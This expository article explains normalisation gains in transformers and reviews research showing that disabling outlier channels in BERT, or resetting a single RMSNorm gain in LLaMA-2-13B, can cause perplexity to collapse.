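# Single-weight fragility in large language models: how changing one normalisation gain can destroy perplexity

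## Normalisation layers, gains and perplexity

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts from simple or random starting values. Carefully chosen cuts can remove many of a trained model's parameters with little loss of performance. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, which has 70 billion, and kept 99% of its performance on a set of test tasks.

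A model shows single-weight fragility when changing one stored number ruins its predictions. The central example dates from 2023, when resetting one number in LLaMA-2-13B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.865 to 83,224. That number was a gain, a multiplier inside a normalisation layer. The effect of such an edit depends on where the layer sits and what the gain multiplies.

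### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

LLaMA-2-13B is a transformer with the design that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes for the whole LLaMA family. That design also shaped later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, and each coordinate of the vector is called a channel. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 channels and 40 layers (*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, 2023), numbered here from 0 to 39.

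Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block carries information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The block adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by two wide matrices (the gate and up matrices), applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the results, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate and maps the product back to 5,120 channels.

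Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it. If $h_b$ is the vector that arrives at block $b$, $N_b$ the normalisation and $F_b$ the block itself, then

$$h_{b+1} = h_b + F_b(N_b(h_b)).$$

This running vector, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Re-Introducing LayerNorm*, attribute the need for normalisation to this vector growing longer as the layers add to it. Sun and colleagues point out that when one block adds an extreme value to a channel, the value persists until a later block adds its opposite. After layer 39, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the stream into 32,000 scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities for the next token.

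### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the gain

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common normalisers. For a vector $x$ with $d$ channels, LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $d$ values and returns, for channel $i$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain and $\beta_i$ the bias, both learned. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and divided by the root mean square instead. In the form that LLaMA uses, which has no bias either, RMSNorm is

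$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}.$$

(In practice the code also adds a tiny constant under the root, to avoid division by zero.)

All the channels of a token share one divisor, so a single large channel shrinks the rest. For example, the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 50, so division gives roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The squares of the normalised values sum to $d$, the number of channels, so no value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 71.6 for 5,120 channels.

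The gain acts after this division. Each channel has its own gain, which is the same for every token. Gains normally start at 1, where they have no effect, and training adjusts them together with the other weights. Resetting a gain to 1 returns its channel to its untrained scale, while the rest of the network keeps the values it learned alongside the old gain. Deleting the channel would instead require a gain of 0. LLaMA-2-13B has two normalisation modules in each layer and one at the end, for a total of 81 modules and 414,720 gains, about 0.003% of its parameters.

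Zhang and Sennrich designed RMSNorm to be faster than LayerNorm. In their tests it cut running time by 7% to 64% and matched LayerNorm in quality. Later measurements suggest why quality did not suffer. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden vectors and the vector whose entries are all 1, which is the direction that subtracting the mean removes. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the average angle was close to 90 degrees even before normalisation. In most models, therefore, the mean is already near zero and the two formulas give almost the same result, apart from the bias. This is some reason to apply findings about LayerNorm gains to RMSNorm models. RMSNorm is now the usual choice, and *Bug or Feature$^2$*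 (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use it.

### Normalising before or after the sum

The same module can sit in different places. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two main arrangements. Leaving out the block index, they are

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h' = h + F(N(h)), \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm:}\quad h' = N(h + F(h)).$$

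The original transformer and BERT, a language model from 2018, are post-norm. Xiong and colleagues showed that this design produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to climb slowly from a very small value. In one of their translation experiments, the post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with this warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) normalised the input of each block in *LLaMA* to improve training stability, and LLaMA-2 kept this arrangement.

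Editing a gain has quite different effects in the two designs. In a pre-norm model the gain sits on a side branch, so changing it alters the input to one block but leaves $h$ unchanged on the main path. The edit can reach the stream only through that block's output, which the model adds to $h$. This output may differ from the original in every channel, or hardly at all. In a post-norm model the gain sits on the main path. Multiplying it by some factor multiplies its channel of the stream by the same factor for every token, and the altered value goes both into the next block and around it.

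Some recent models fit neither description. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) classes Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as pre-norm, but Gemma 2 as normalising both before and after each block. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a similar arrangement in Gemma 3. He also describes OLMo 2 as placing a normaliser after the block but inside the residual branch. A gain in that position scales one channel of what the block adds to the residual stream, but does not change what the stream already contains.

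### Folding a gain into the next matrix

In a pre-norm transformer a matrix multiplication comes directly after each normaliser. *MXNorm* (2026) spells out the pattern: one RMSNorm precedes the query, key and value matrices, and another precedes the two input matrices of the feed-forward block. Since scaling and matrix multiplication are both linear, the gains can move into the matrix $W$ that follows:

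$$\left(\frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)} \odot g\right) W \;=\; \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\text{diag}(g)\,W .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means channel-by-channel multiplication, and $\text{diag}(g)$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. To check the identity, let $n = x/\text{rms}(x)$. Output $k$ on the left side is $\sum_i (n_i g_i) W_{ik}$, which equals output $k$ on the right side, $\sum_i n_i (g_i W_{ik})$. Since $n$ does not depend on the gains, multiplying $g_j$ by a constant $c$ changes only the terms with $i=j$. Multiplying row $j$ of $W$ by $c$ instead has the same effect.

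"Row" here assumes that token vectors are rows, as in *SliceGPT*. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, write vectors as columns and derive the same result for attention, with the gain scaling a column of each matrix. With LayerNorm, the gains fold in the same way and the bias adds a constant, $\beta W$, to the output. In a post-norm model, folding the gains into only the next matrices fails because the residual connection also carries the scaled vector past the next block.

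Engineers routinely rely on this identity. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, first absorbs the gains into neighbouring matrices, and Sun and colleagues omit the gains from their equations.

For the normaliser before an attention block in LLaMA-2-13B the count is short. The vector has 5,120 channels, and the query, key and value matrices are each 5,120 by 5,120. (The 70B version shares keys and values among groups of attention heads to save memory, which makes two of its three matrices narrower. The 13B version does not.) Row $j$ has 5,120 entries in each matrix, so one gain controls

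$$3 \times 5{,}120 = 15{,}360$$

matrix entries. In the normaliser before a feed-forward block, one gain governs more than 27,000 entries of the gate and up matrices.

The edit changes "one parameter" only in the parametrisation that Meta happened to release. If the gains are first folded into the weight matrices that follow them, the model has the same outputs (up to rounding) but no gains left to reset. The same edit then means rescaling 15,360 numbers together, one in every 5,120 entries of the three matrices affected. This makes the phrase "one weight in 13 billion" somewhat less strange, but the edit is still small by ordinary standards, since it concerns one input channel of one block.

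The algebra also gives the exact form of the disturbance. If a gain moves from $g_j$ to 1, the output of each following matrix changes by

$$(1-g_j)\; n_j\; W_{j},$$

where $W_j$ is row $j$ of that matrix. A gain that training had left at 1 produces no change. A gain that training had pushed down to 0.01 makes the reset a hundredfold amplification of its channel, although even this does little for a token whose normalised value $n_j$ is close to zero. Inside attention the effect can compound. A score is the product of a query and a key, and the gain enters both. Multiplying $g_j$ by $c$ multiplies by $c^2$ the part of the score in which channel $j$ meets itself, and by $c$ the parts in which it meets other channels. The softmax then exponentiates the total. How large these quantities are in a trained model is a matter for measurement.

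Two models that compute the same function can still learn differently. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), on collaborative training in which no participant holds the full weights, moves the gains into the next matrices at the outset and treats this as equivalent to removing them. That is right about which functions the model can express. But Ba and colleagues had warned that learning may behave very differently under different parametrisations of one function, and the gradients show how. For a loss $L$ and matrix output $y$,

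$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j} = n_j \sum_k W_{jk}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = n_j\, g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}.$$

In training, the update to a gain depends on a whole row of the matrix, whereas the update to each matrix entry depends on that entry's own output. Training with explicit gains can therefore change a channel's scale through a single parameter, which training without them cannot do.

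### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that it did not write. The model runs over $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and at each position one notes the probability $p$ that it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

The expression inside the exponential is the average next-token loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. In the university lecture slides *N-Grams and Language Models*, Singh (2023) gives an equivalent form, the $N$th root of the inverse probability of the whole text, and interprets perplexity as a weighted average branching factor. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally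 likely tokens.

A model that spread its probability evenly over LLaMA-2's vocabulary would give each token a probability of 1/32,000. Its average loss would be $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.37$ nats, and its perplexity would be 32,000. This is a useful benchmark for a damaged model, but perplexity has no upper limit. To score worse than uniform guessing, a model must put its probability on the wrong tokens and leave very little for the right ones.

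A model whose perplexity is above the uniform level need not do worse than uniform guessing at every token. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of one half at every second position and one in a billion at the others. Its perplexity is $\sqrt{2 \times 10^9}$, about 44,700, which is well above the uniform level even though half of its predictions are good. Perplexity alone, however large, does not distinguish a model that fails on every token from one that fails catastrophically on some of them.

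## 2021–2022: outlier LayerNorm parameters in BERT and its relatives

By 2020, several experiments had suggested that transformers tolerate heavy pruning, the removal of parameters or whole components from a trained model. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large share of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and lost little performance. Other studies used BERT, which learns by predicting randomly hidden words in a text. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, deleted the 30–40% of its weights closest to zero and found no effect on its pretraining loss or on later tasks. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), versions of BERT that lacked 40% to 90% of the weights, depending on the task, still matched the full model after training on that task. Prasanna, Rogers and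 Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, retrained the parts of BERT that looked least useful and found that these parts scored, on average, close to older recurrent networks.

These researchers were looking for parts that a model can do without, and most of them retrained the model after removing them. Their results left open whether a few weights are indispensable.

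### Finding and disabling outlier channels

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found such weights in LayerNorm. BERT-base has 12 layers, 768 channels and about 110 million parameters. Each layer has one LayerNorm module after the attention block and another after the feed-forward block. The second produces the layer's output, and the researchers focused their search on its gains and biases.

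The search used a three-sigma rule. In each layer, the team computed the mean and standard deviation of the 768 gains, and did the same for the 768 biases. Channel $i$ stood out in that layer if

$$|g_i-\bar g| \ge 3\,s_g \quad\text{and}\quad |\beta_i-\bar\beta| \ge 3\,s_\beta .$$

A channel counted as an outlier if it met both conditions in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, channels 308 and 381. For BERT-large, the team lowered the requirement to a third of the layers, and for RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, it lowered the threshold to two standard deviations.

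In the paper's statistics for BERT-base, the outlier parameters stand out by being far above or far below the average, although the paper describes them as high-magnitude. The average gain is about 0.8 in most layers. Channel 381 has a below-average gain in all 12 layers, and the smallest gain of all 768 channels in layers 3 to 8. Channel 308 has unusually small gains in the early layers but the largest gain of all in layers 7 to 10, where it reaches 1.671. The biases vary in sign as well as size.

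Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a channel by setting its gain and bias to 0 in the output LayerNorm of every layer. LayerNorm then returns 0 in that channel for every token. Because BERT is post-norm, this erases the channel from the residual stream at the end of each layer. In BERT-base, the edit changes 24 numbers per channel, a gain and a bias in each of 12 layers.

### Losses and controls

Kovaleva and colleagues measured the average loss on hidden words in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives their results, with the number of zeroed parameters in brackets. The last column is an average over 1,000 random sets of ordinary channels, each with as many channels as the model has outliers.

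| Model | Full model | Most damaging outlier | All outliers | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 (8) | 2.93 (16) | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 (16) | 3.21 (32) | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 (24) | 4.53 (48) | 2.31 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 (24) | 6.92 (72) | 1.96 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 (48) | 5.49 (144) | 2.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 5.23 (24) | 7.85 (48) | 2.00 |

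The paper's text and table give different figures for RoBERTa. According to the text, zeroing 24 parameters multiplies the loss by almost 4. In the table, zeroing 24 parameters raises the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, a factor of 2.6, and it rises to 7.85, a factor of 3.9, only when the 48 parameters of both outliers are zeroed. The table's figures are the ones to use.

If the losses are in nats, as is usual, RoBERTa's perplexity on hidden words rises from about 7 to about 2,600. That is severe, but still better than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 9.2 nats even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens. The damaged model also changed words that were not hidden. In a sentence praising the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror, it replaced "action" with "dinner". Disabling two random channels instead hardly changed the model's output.

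Random channels are a weak control because most of them have ordinary parameters. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore also disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base and their paired biases, which raised the loss to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and their paired gains raised it to 3.42. Disabling the two outlier channels, which have the same number of parameters, raised it to 4.53. Size alone therefore does not account for the damage, and the team concluded that it also matters that the outliers recur in the same channel. The comparison is less clear for a single channel, since disabling channel 381 alone gave a loss of 2.44, lower than disabling the 12 largest gains (2.72) or the 12 largest biases (3.21) with their paired parameters.

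The loss also depends on how many layers are edited. Zeroing both outliers in layer 0 alone, or in layer 11 alone, had little effect. Zeroing them in layers 10 and 11 raised the loss to 2.67, and the loss grew as earlier layers were added.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

Users normally fine-tune BERT by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned it for the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and disabled the two outliers either before or after fine-tuning.

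On STS-B, a test of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, the full model scored 88.8, where 100 would be perfect correlation with human ratings. Disabling both outlier channels after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by 1.6. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the losses were 32.3 and 2.9 points. Disabling random pairs of channels lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on any task, even after fine-tuning. The two outliers also had different roles. Disabling channel 308 alone lowered the score by 23.4 points on STS-B but about 2 on CoLA, while disabling channel 381 alone lowered it by 4.4 on STS-B and 22.2 on CoLA.

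Fine-tuning on STS-B could hardly have restored the zeroed parameters. The task has about 7,000 training examples, so four passes with batches of 64 make some 440 updates. At a learning rate of 0.00005, Adam, the usual optimiser, would move a parameter by only about 0.02 in total, whereas the original gains of the two channels lay between 0.185 and 1.671. The recovery must therefore have come mostly from small changes to the rest of the network.

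When Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with random starting weights and some components removed, it scored only 14 on STS-B. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that BERT kept most of what it had learned in pretraining after losing the outliers, rather than relearning the task from nothing. The later layers had come to rely on certain values in two channels and failed when those values vanished, but on the GLUE tasks a little training was enough for them to work without those values. Kovaleva and colleagues did not test whether brief training would also restore the model's ability to predict hidden words.

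### When the outliers emerge

The same team trained a BERT-medium (8 layers, 512 channels) from scratch to watch outliers form. The gains and biases began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. By the end, one channel, number 417, met the three-sigma rule, whereas the published BERT-medium had two outliers in other positions. Two published copies of BERT-base also had their outliers in different places. Outlier positions therefore vary between training runs of the same architecture.

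Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, pointed out that the 50,000-step mark coincided with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, which could explain both changes. They took saved copies of a full BERT-base from a 2-million-step training run, fine-tuned each one, then disabled its outliers and measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling the more damaging outlier had a clear effect from about step 80,000. The damage grew until about step 1,000,000, so the model's reliance on that channel kept building long after warm-up. The damage then fluctuated and slowly eased.

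Puccetti and colleagues also repeated the original test with five fine-tuning runs and confirmed that disabling both outliers of BERT-base lowered accuracy on MNLI, from 84.5% to 58.4%. However, they tightened the definition of an outlier to a channel that does at least five times as much damage on MNLI as others. Outliers are therefore harmful by definition, and the finding is only that such channels exist.

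### Position and token frequency

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, independently found the extreme channels by examining the vectors that BERT and RoBERTa produce. In RoBERTa-base, channel 588 had the largest value in every vector they examined, and channel 77 had the smallest value in 88% of them. Kovaleva and colleagues found the same two channels by examining the parameters.

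Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to the positional embeddings, learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token to mark its place in the text. In BERT, only the embedding of the first position had the extreme value, yet after the first LayerNorm it appeared in every token. They proposed that because all tokens share the same gains and biases, parameters that preserve a useful signal at one position also produce it at the others, and the residual connections carry it to later layers.

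As a test, they trained RoBERTa-base twice from scratch, with and without positional embeddings. The outliers appeared only in the model with positional embeddings. But the other model had no information about word order, and its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first. Since outliers seem to form as a model learns to predict well, their absence from such a poor model is weak evidence about their cause. The explanation also cannot apply unchanged to LLaMA, which encodes position inside attention and adds no positional vectors to the residual stream.

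In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues set the outlier channels to 0 in the finished vectors and trained a simple classifier on the result. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, BERT's accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.4%, and RoBERTa's rose slightly. This is consistent with the fragility shown in *BERT Busters*, because Luo and colleagues changed vectors that the network had already computed, so no later block received the altered values. Later blocks depend on the outlier channels much more than a classifier trained on the finished vectors does.

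Puccetti and colleagues proposed token frequency as the explanation instead. They ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and compared each token's value in the outlier channels with how common that token is in the pretraining data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, far above that for random channels. With the outliers disabled, BERT predicted common words more often and rare ones less often.

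They also found a connection with attention. In many of BERT's heads, most tokens attend to the same few targets, such as punctuation and the special markers that open a text and separate its parts. When they zeroed the outliers, this pattern disappeared from the example they plotted. Across 1,500 passages, the tokens with high values in the outlier channels tended to be the ones that drew attention. This anticipated the 2024 work on massive activations.

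To test whether the correlation was causal, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models on altered data. The first model's data had a separator after every sentence, and disabling the model's worst outlier cut its MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's data had about a tenth as many separators, and accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third model, the team randomly replaced many common words with rare ones, and disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

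The third result supports the frequency hypothesis, although Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambled text also produced a worse model. The second result is hard to reconcile with it. If frequent separators caused the outliers, making separators rare should have reduced the damage, but the damage more than doubled. The team suggested that this model relied more on its one remaining outlier. In BERT, one outlier did the most damage in the middle layers, where its link with frequency was strongest, while the other did the most in the last layers, where the link was weak. The team concluded that both frequency and position may play a part.

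### Gains that amplify outliers

The extreme channels made the models harder to quantise. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, and 6 bits allow only 64 different values. If a few channels reach −60 while the rest stay near zero, evenly spaced levels are almost 1 apart, so most ordinary values are rounded to the same few levels.

In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) traced much of this problem to the gains in the LayerNorm after the attention block. In BERT, this module's gains and outputs had outliers in the same channels, including channel 308. A channel can apparently have a very large gain in this module and a very small one in the output LayerNorm that Kovaleva and colleagues studied. Leaving out the gain made the outputs much easier to compress. In layer 6, the cosine similarity between the 6-bit outputs and the exact ones rose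 from 93.3% to 99.0%.

Dropping the gain would change the model's output, so the method folds it into the next block's matrices. Because BERT is post-norm, the method also applies the gain on the residual path around that block. With a basic 6-bit scheme, moving the gain in this way raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 34.9% to 53.5%. Adding a method for clipping extreme values raised it to 83.4%, compared with 87.8% for the uncompressed model.

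The damage in the clipping tests also depended on the size of the disturbance. Wei and colleagues capped the negative outputs of the same LayerNorm modules in a BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering test. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.3% with a cap at −45, to 85.5% at −35 and to 72.7% at −25. BERT's accuracy evidently depends on large negative values there, though not on the most extreme ones.

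Wei and colleagues tried to keep the gains small by penalising the LayerNorm parameters during fine-tuning, but found it hard to shrink the large gains without hurting performance. They conjectured that such gains are useful to the model.

### GPT-2 and later models

Kovaleva and colleagues found similarly sensitive channels in three other models with LayerNorm at the end of each layer. Disabling two channels raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART.

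Like LLaMA, GPT-2 is a pre-norm model that predicts the next token. Each of its layers ends with the last matrix of the feed-forward block, so it required a different edit. The team zeroed the weights and biases that produce one channel of that block's output in every layer. This changed about 185,000 of the 770 million parameters (0.024%) and raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Zeroing six channels multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

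Kovaleva and colleagues attributed GPT-2's resistance to its size, but its design may also matter. In BERT, their edit erased everything in the channel, whereas in GPT-2 it only stopped the feed-forward blocks from adding to the channel and left in place whatever the token's first vector and the attention blocks had put there. The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence of how changing the gains would affect a pre-norm model.

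The work on BERT showed that a trained transformer can depend on a fixed channel through many of its layers. Random tests are likely to miss such a channel because only 2 of BERT-base's 768 channels are outliers. Puccetti and colleagues came closest to a single-weight edit by zeroing one channel's gain and bias in one layer at a time. None of these studies edited the gains of a pre-norm language model or set a gain back to 1.

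## 2023: resetting one RMSNorm gain in LLaMA-2-13B

In October 2023 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai edited single gains in LLaMA-2, a pre-norm language model. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a part of the model that handles language, by analogy with the language areas of the human brain. They turned to the gains late in the search, after identifying two channels of the residual stream. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, reprints most of the single-gain results and adds details missing from the first paper.

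### From groups of channels to a single channel

Zhao and colleagues began by training LLaMA-2 further on text in six languages and noting which weights changed least, on the theory that these weights hold what all languages share. The weights clustered in certain rows and columns of the matrices, many of which belong to particular channels. In one test, the team picked the five channels that changed least in each layer and perturbed the matching rows of the query, key and value matrices and columns of the attention-output matrix. This raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-13B to 5,284, compared with 5.93 when they perturbed five random channels.

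The least-moving channels could differ from layer to layer, so the team next tested whether any one channel mattered throughout the model. They perturbed one channel at a time in all 40 layers. In each layer, they edited one column of the attention-output matrix and one of the feed-forward down matrix, which together produce everything the layer adds to that channel. Zhang and colleagues specify that they randomly initialised these columns, replacing the trained values with random starting ones. The two columns have 5,120 and 13,824 entries, so each test overwrote about 758,000 numbers across the 40 layers.

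| Channel perturbed in all layers | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.865 | – |
| 2100 | 22.248 | 1.33 |
| 4743 | 7.103 | 0.19 |
| 1419 | 6.077 | 0.04 |
| 3837 | 6.061 | 0.03 |
| 3832 | 6.025 | 0.03 |
| 4200 (random choice) | 5.868 | 0.00 |
| 2800 (random choice) | 5.864 | 0.00 |

Both papers single out channels 2100 and 4743 from the model's 5,120. Resetting channel 2100 did about seven times as much damage, in nats, as resetting channel 4743. The team tested only the channels that the earlier experiments had flagged, plus two random ones for comparison, so this test alone could have missed another important channel.

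Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) provided better support for the choice a few months later in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They measured values in the residual stream without looking for language areas, and in LLaMA-2-13B they found extreme values in just two channels, again 2100 and 4743.

### Editing one gain

A column of the attention-output or down matrix holds the input weights of one output neuron, so Zhao and colleagues reasoned that disturbing the neuron's output directly should have a similar effect to disturbing the column. They therefore moved from columns to RMSNorm gains, which they regarded as a way to do this.

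In a pre-norm model, the two edits differ more than this argument suggests. Overwriting a column changes what a block adds to the residual stream, while changing a gain alters only the input one block takes from it. The gain test is therefore best treated as a separate experiment, and its results may differ from those of the all-layer test.

The edited module is the RMSNorm before the attention block, although the software calls it "input layer norm". The papers number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second of the 40. The team made two kinds of edit, one at a time and without retraining. The first reset the gain to 1, its value before pretraining, and the second multiplied the trained gain by 10.

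The test text was Chinese, but neither paper names the collection. The unedited model scored 7.838 on the group's main Chinese test set, so the baseline of 5.865 must come from other text. The most likely source is articles from the messaging service WeChat, because the same model scored 6.01 on them even after the team perturbed a random 1% of its weights.

The table gives all the results of the two edits. The last column converts each perplexity to the average loss per token.

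| Gain edited | Edit | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.865 | 1.77 |
| Layer 1, channel 2100 | Reset to 1 | 83,224.078 | 11.33 |
| Layer 1, channel 2100 | Multiplied by 10 | 4,363.462 | 8.38 |
| Layer 0, channel 2100 | Reset to 1 | 5.866 | 1.77 |
| Layer 0, channel 2100 | Multiplied by 10 | 5.866 | 1.77 |
| Layer 1, channel 2800 | Reset to 1 | 5.860 | 1.77 |
| Layer 1, channel 2800 | Multiplied by 10 | 5.859 | 1.77 |
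| Layer 1, channel 4200 | Reset to 1 | 5.858 | 1.77 |
| Layer 1, channel 4200 | Multiplied by 10 | 5.864 | 1.77 |

Resetting the gain of channel 2100 in layer 1 added 9.56 nats to the average loss, raising it above the 10.37 nats of uniform guessing. The model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) fell from about 1 in 6 to 1 in 83,224. After the tenfold increase, the loss was still about 2 nats lower than that of uniform guessing.

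Resetting one parameter in one layer made LLaMA-2-13B worse than uniform guessing, whereas RoBERTa was still better than uniform guessing after losing 48 outlier parameters.

The other six edits changed the loss by at most about 0.001 nats. All four edits to channels 2800 and 4200 lowered perplexity slightly, but the differences are too small to be evidence of a better model.

The two rows for layer 0 appear only in the 2023 preprint. Zhang and colleagues reprint the other rows with identical values but omit these two without comment. The contrast between the layers thus rests on two measurements of a single layer 0 gain. These measurements agree and are still informative, since a tenfold increase that ruins the model in layer 1 changed perplexity by 0.001 in layer 0. Neither paper explains the difference, and detailed explanations appeared only in 2026.

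### Text from a model with one gain multiplied by four

Zhao and colleagues also multiplied the gain of channel 2100 in layer 1 by 4. Perplexity on the Chinese text rose to 257.722, corresponding to a loss of 5.55 nats. To illustrate the effect, they gave the model the English prompt "Fudan University is located in" and let it continue.

The unedited model continued with Shanghai, the year the university was founded and its number of students. The edited model began with "Tertian, ancis located", then produced fragments such as "tet", "tete" and "teeth", and broke off after a few stray English words. With the gain of channel 4200 multiplied by 4, the model again placed the university in Shanghai and wrote fluent English, but it gave a different number of students. A harmless edit can therefore change the model's continuation while leaving its perplexity at 5.858.

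The fragments came from a model that was still far better than uniform guessing. Generation is a harsher test than perplexity because the model's own earlier output becomes part of the context, so one bad token makes the next more likely to be bad. In a perplexity measurement, the model sees the correct preceding text at every position. Perplexity on Chinese text also does not show exactly how well the edited model predicted English.

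The figures with the sample texts give the unedited model a perplexity of 5.877 instead of 5.865. The papers do not explain this difference of 0.002 nats, which does not affect the result. In another control, reported in the appendix to the 2023 paper, the team multiplied the gain of an unnamed random channel by 10, and perplexity reached 5.914. This was the largest change in any single-gain control, and it added only 0.006 nats to the loss.

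### How large the edits were

Zhao and colleagues say that "even a slight modification to a single parameter" can badly reduce the quality of a model's output. The edits were slight in that they changed only one stored number, but the smallest multiplied it by four. In the part of each attention score where this channel contributes to both the query and the key, the factor is squared, so the fourfold and tenfold edits become 16-fold and 100-fold. The papers report no changes of 1%, 10% or even 100%, so their results do not show that the model is sensitive to small errors in this gain.

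Resetting a gain to 1 can change it greatly, depending on its trained value $g$. Neither paper gives $g$, but the results contain a clue to it. Multiplying the gain by 10 sets it to $10g$, so if $g$ were 0.1, both edits would set the gain to 1 and give the same perplexity. The reset did far more damage.

Multiplying by 10 also did more damage than multiplying by 4, which suggests that the loss climbs as this gain grows. If the trend continues, the reset must have raised the gain above $10g$, and so

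$$1 > 10g, \qquad g < 0.1.$$

On this reading, the reset multiplied the gain by more than 10. That inference rests on three measurements and assumes the trained gain was positive and below 1. A trained gain well above 1 could also fit the measurements, if the model's performance depended on that high value and the reset lowered it. Checking the trained gain in the released model would show which explanation is right.

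Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that the gains in LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model in the same family, tend to grow with depth, more clearly in the normalisers before the feed-forward blocks than in those before attention. About 99% of channels follow a common trend, and about 1% are outliers. The relative change from resetting a gain to 1 therefore depends on the layer and on whether the channel is an outlier.

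The tenfold edits are therefore the fairer comparison between positions, because each multiplies its gain by the same factor. They still don't disturb the attention block equally, because the change to each matrix output is $9\,g_j n_j W_j$, which also depends on the channel's normalised value $n_j$ and its matrix row $W_j$. An edit can be harmless because $n_j$ is small, because the channel's matrix rows are small, or because later computation dampens the change, and the perplexities alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

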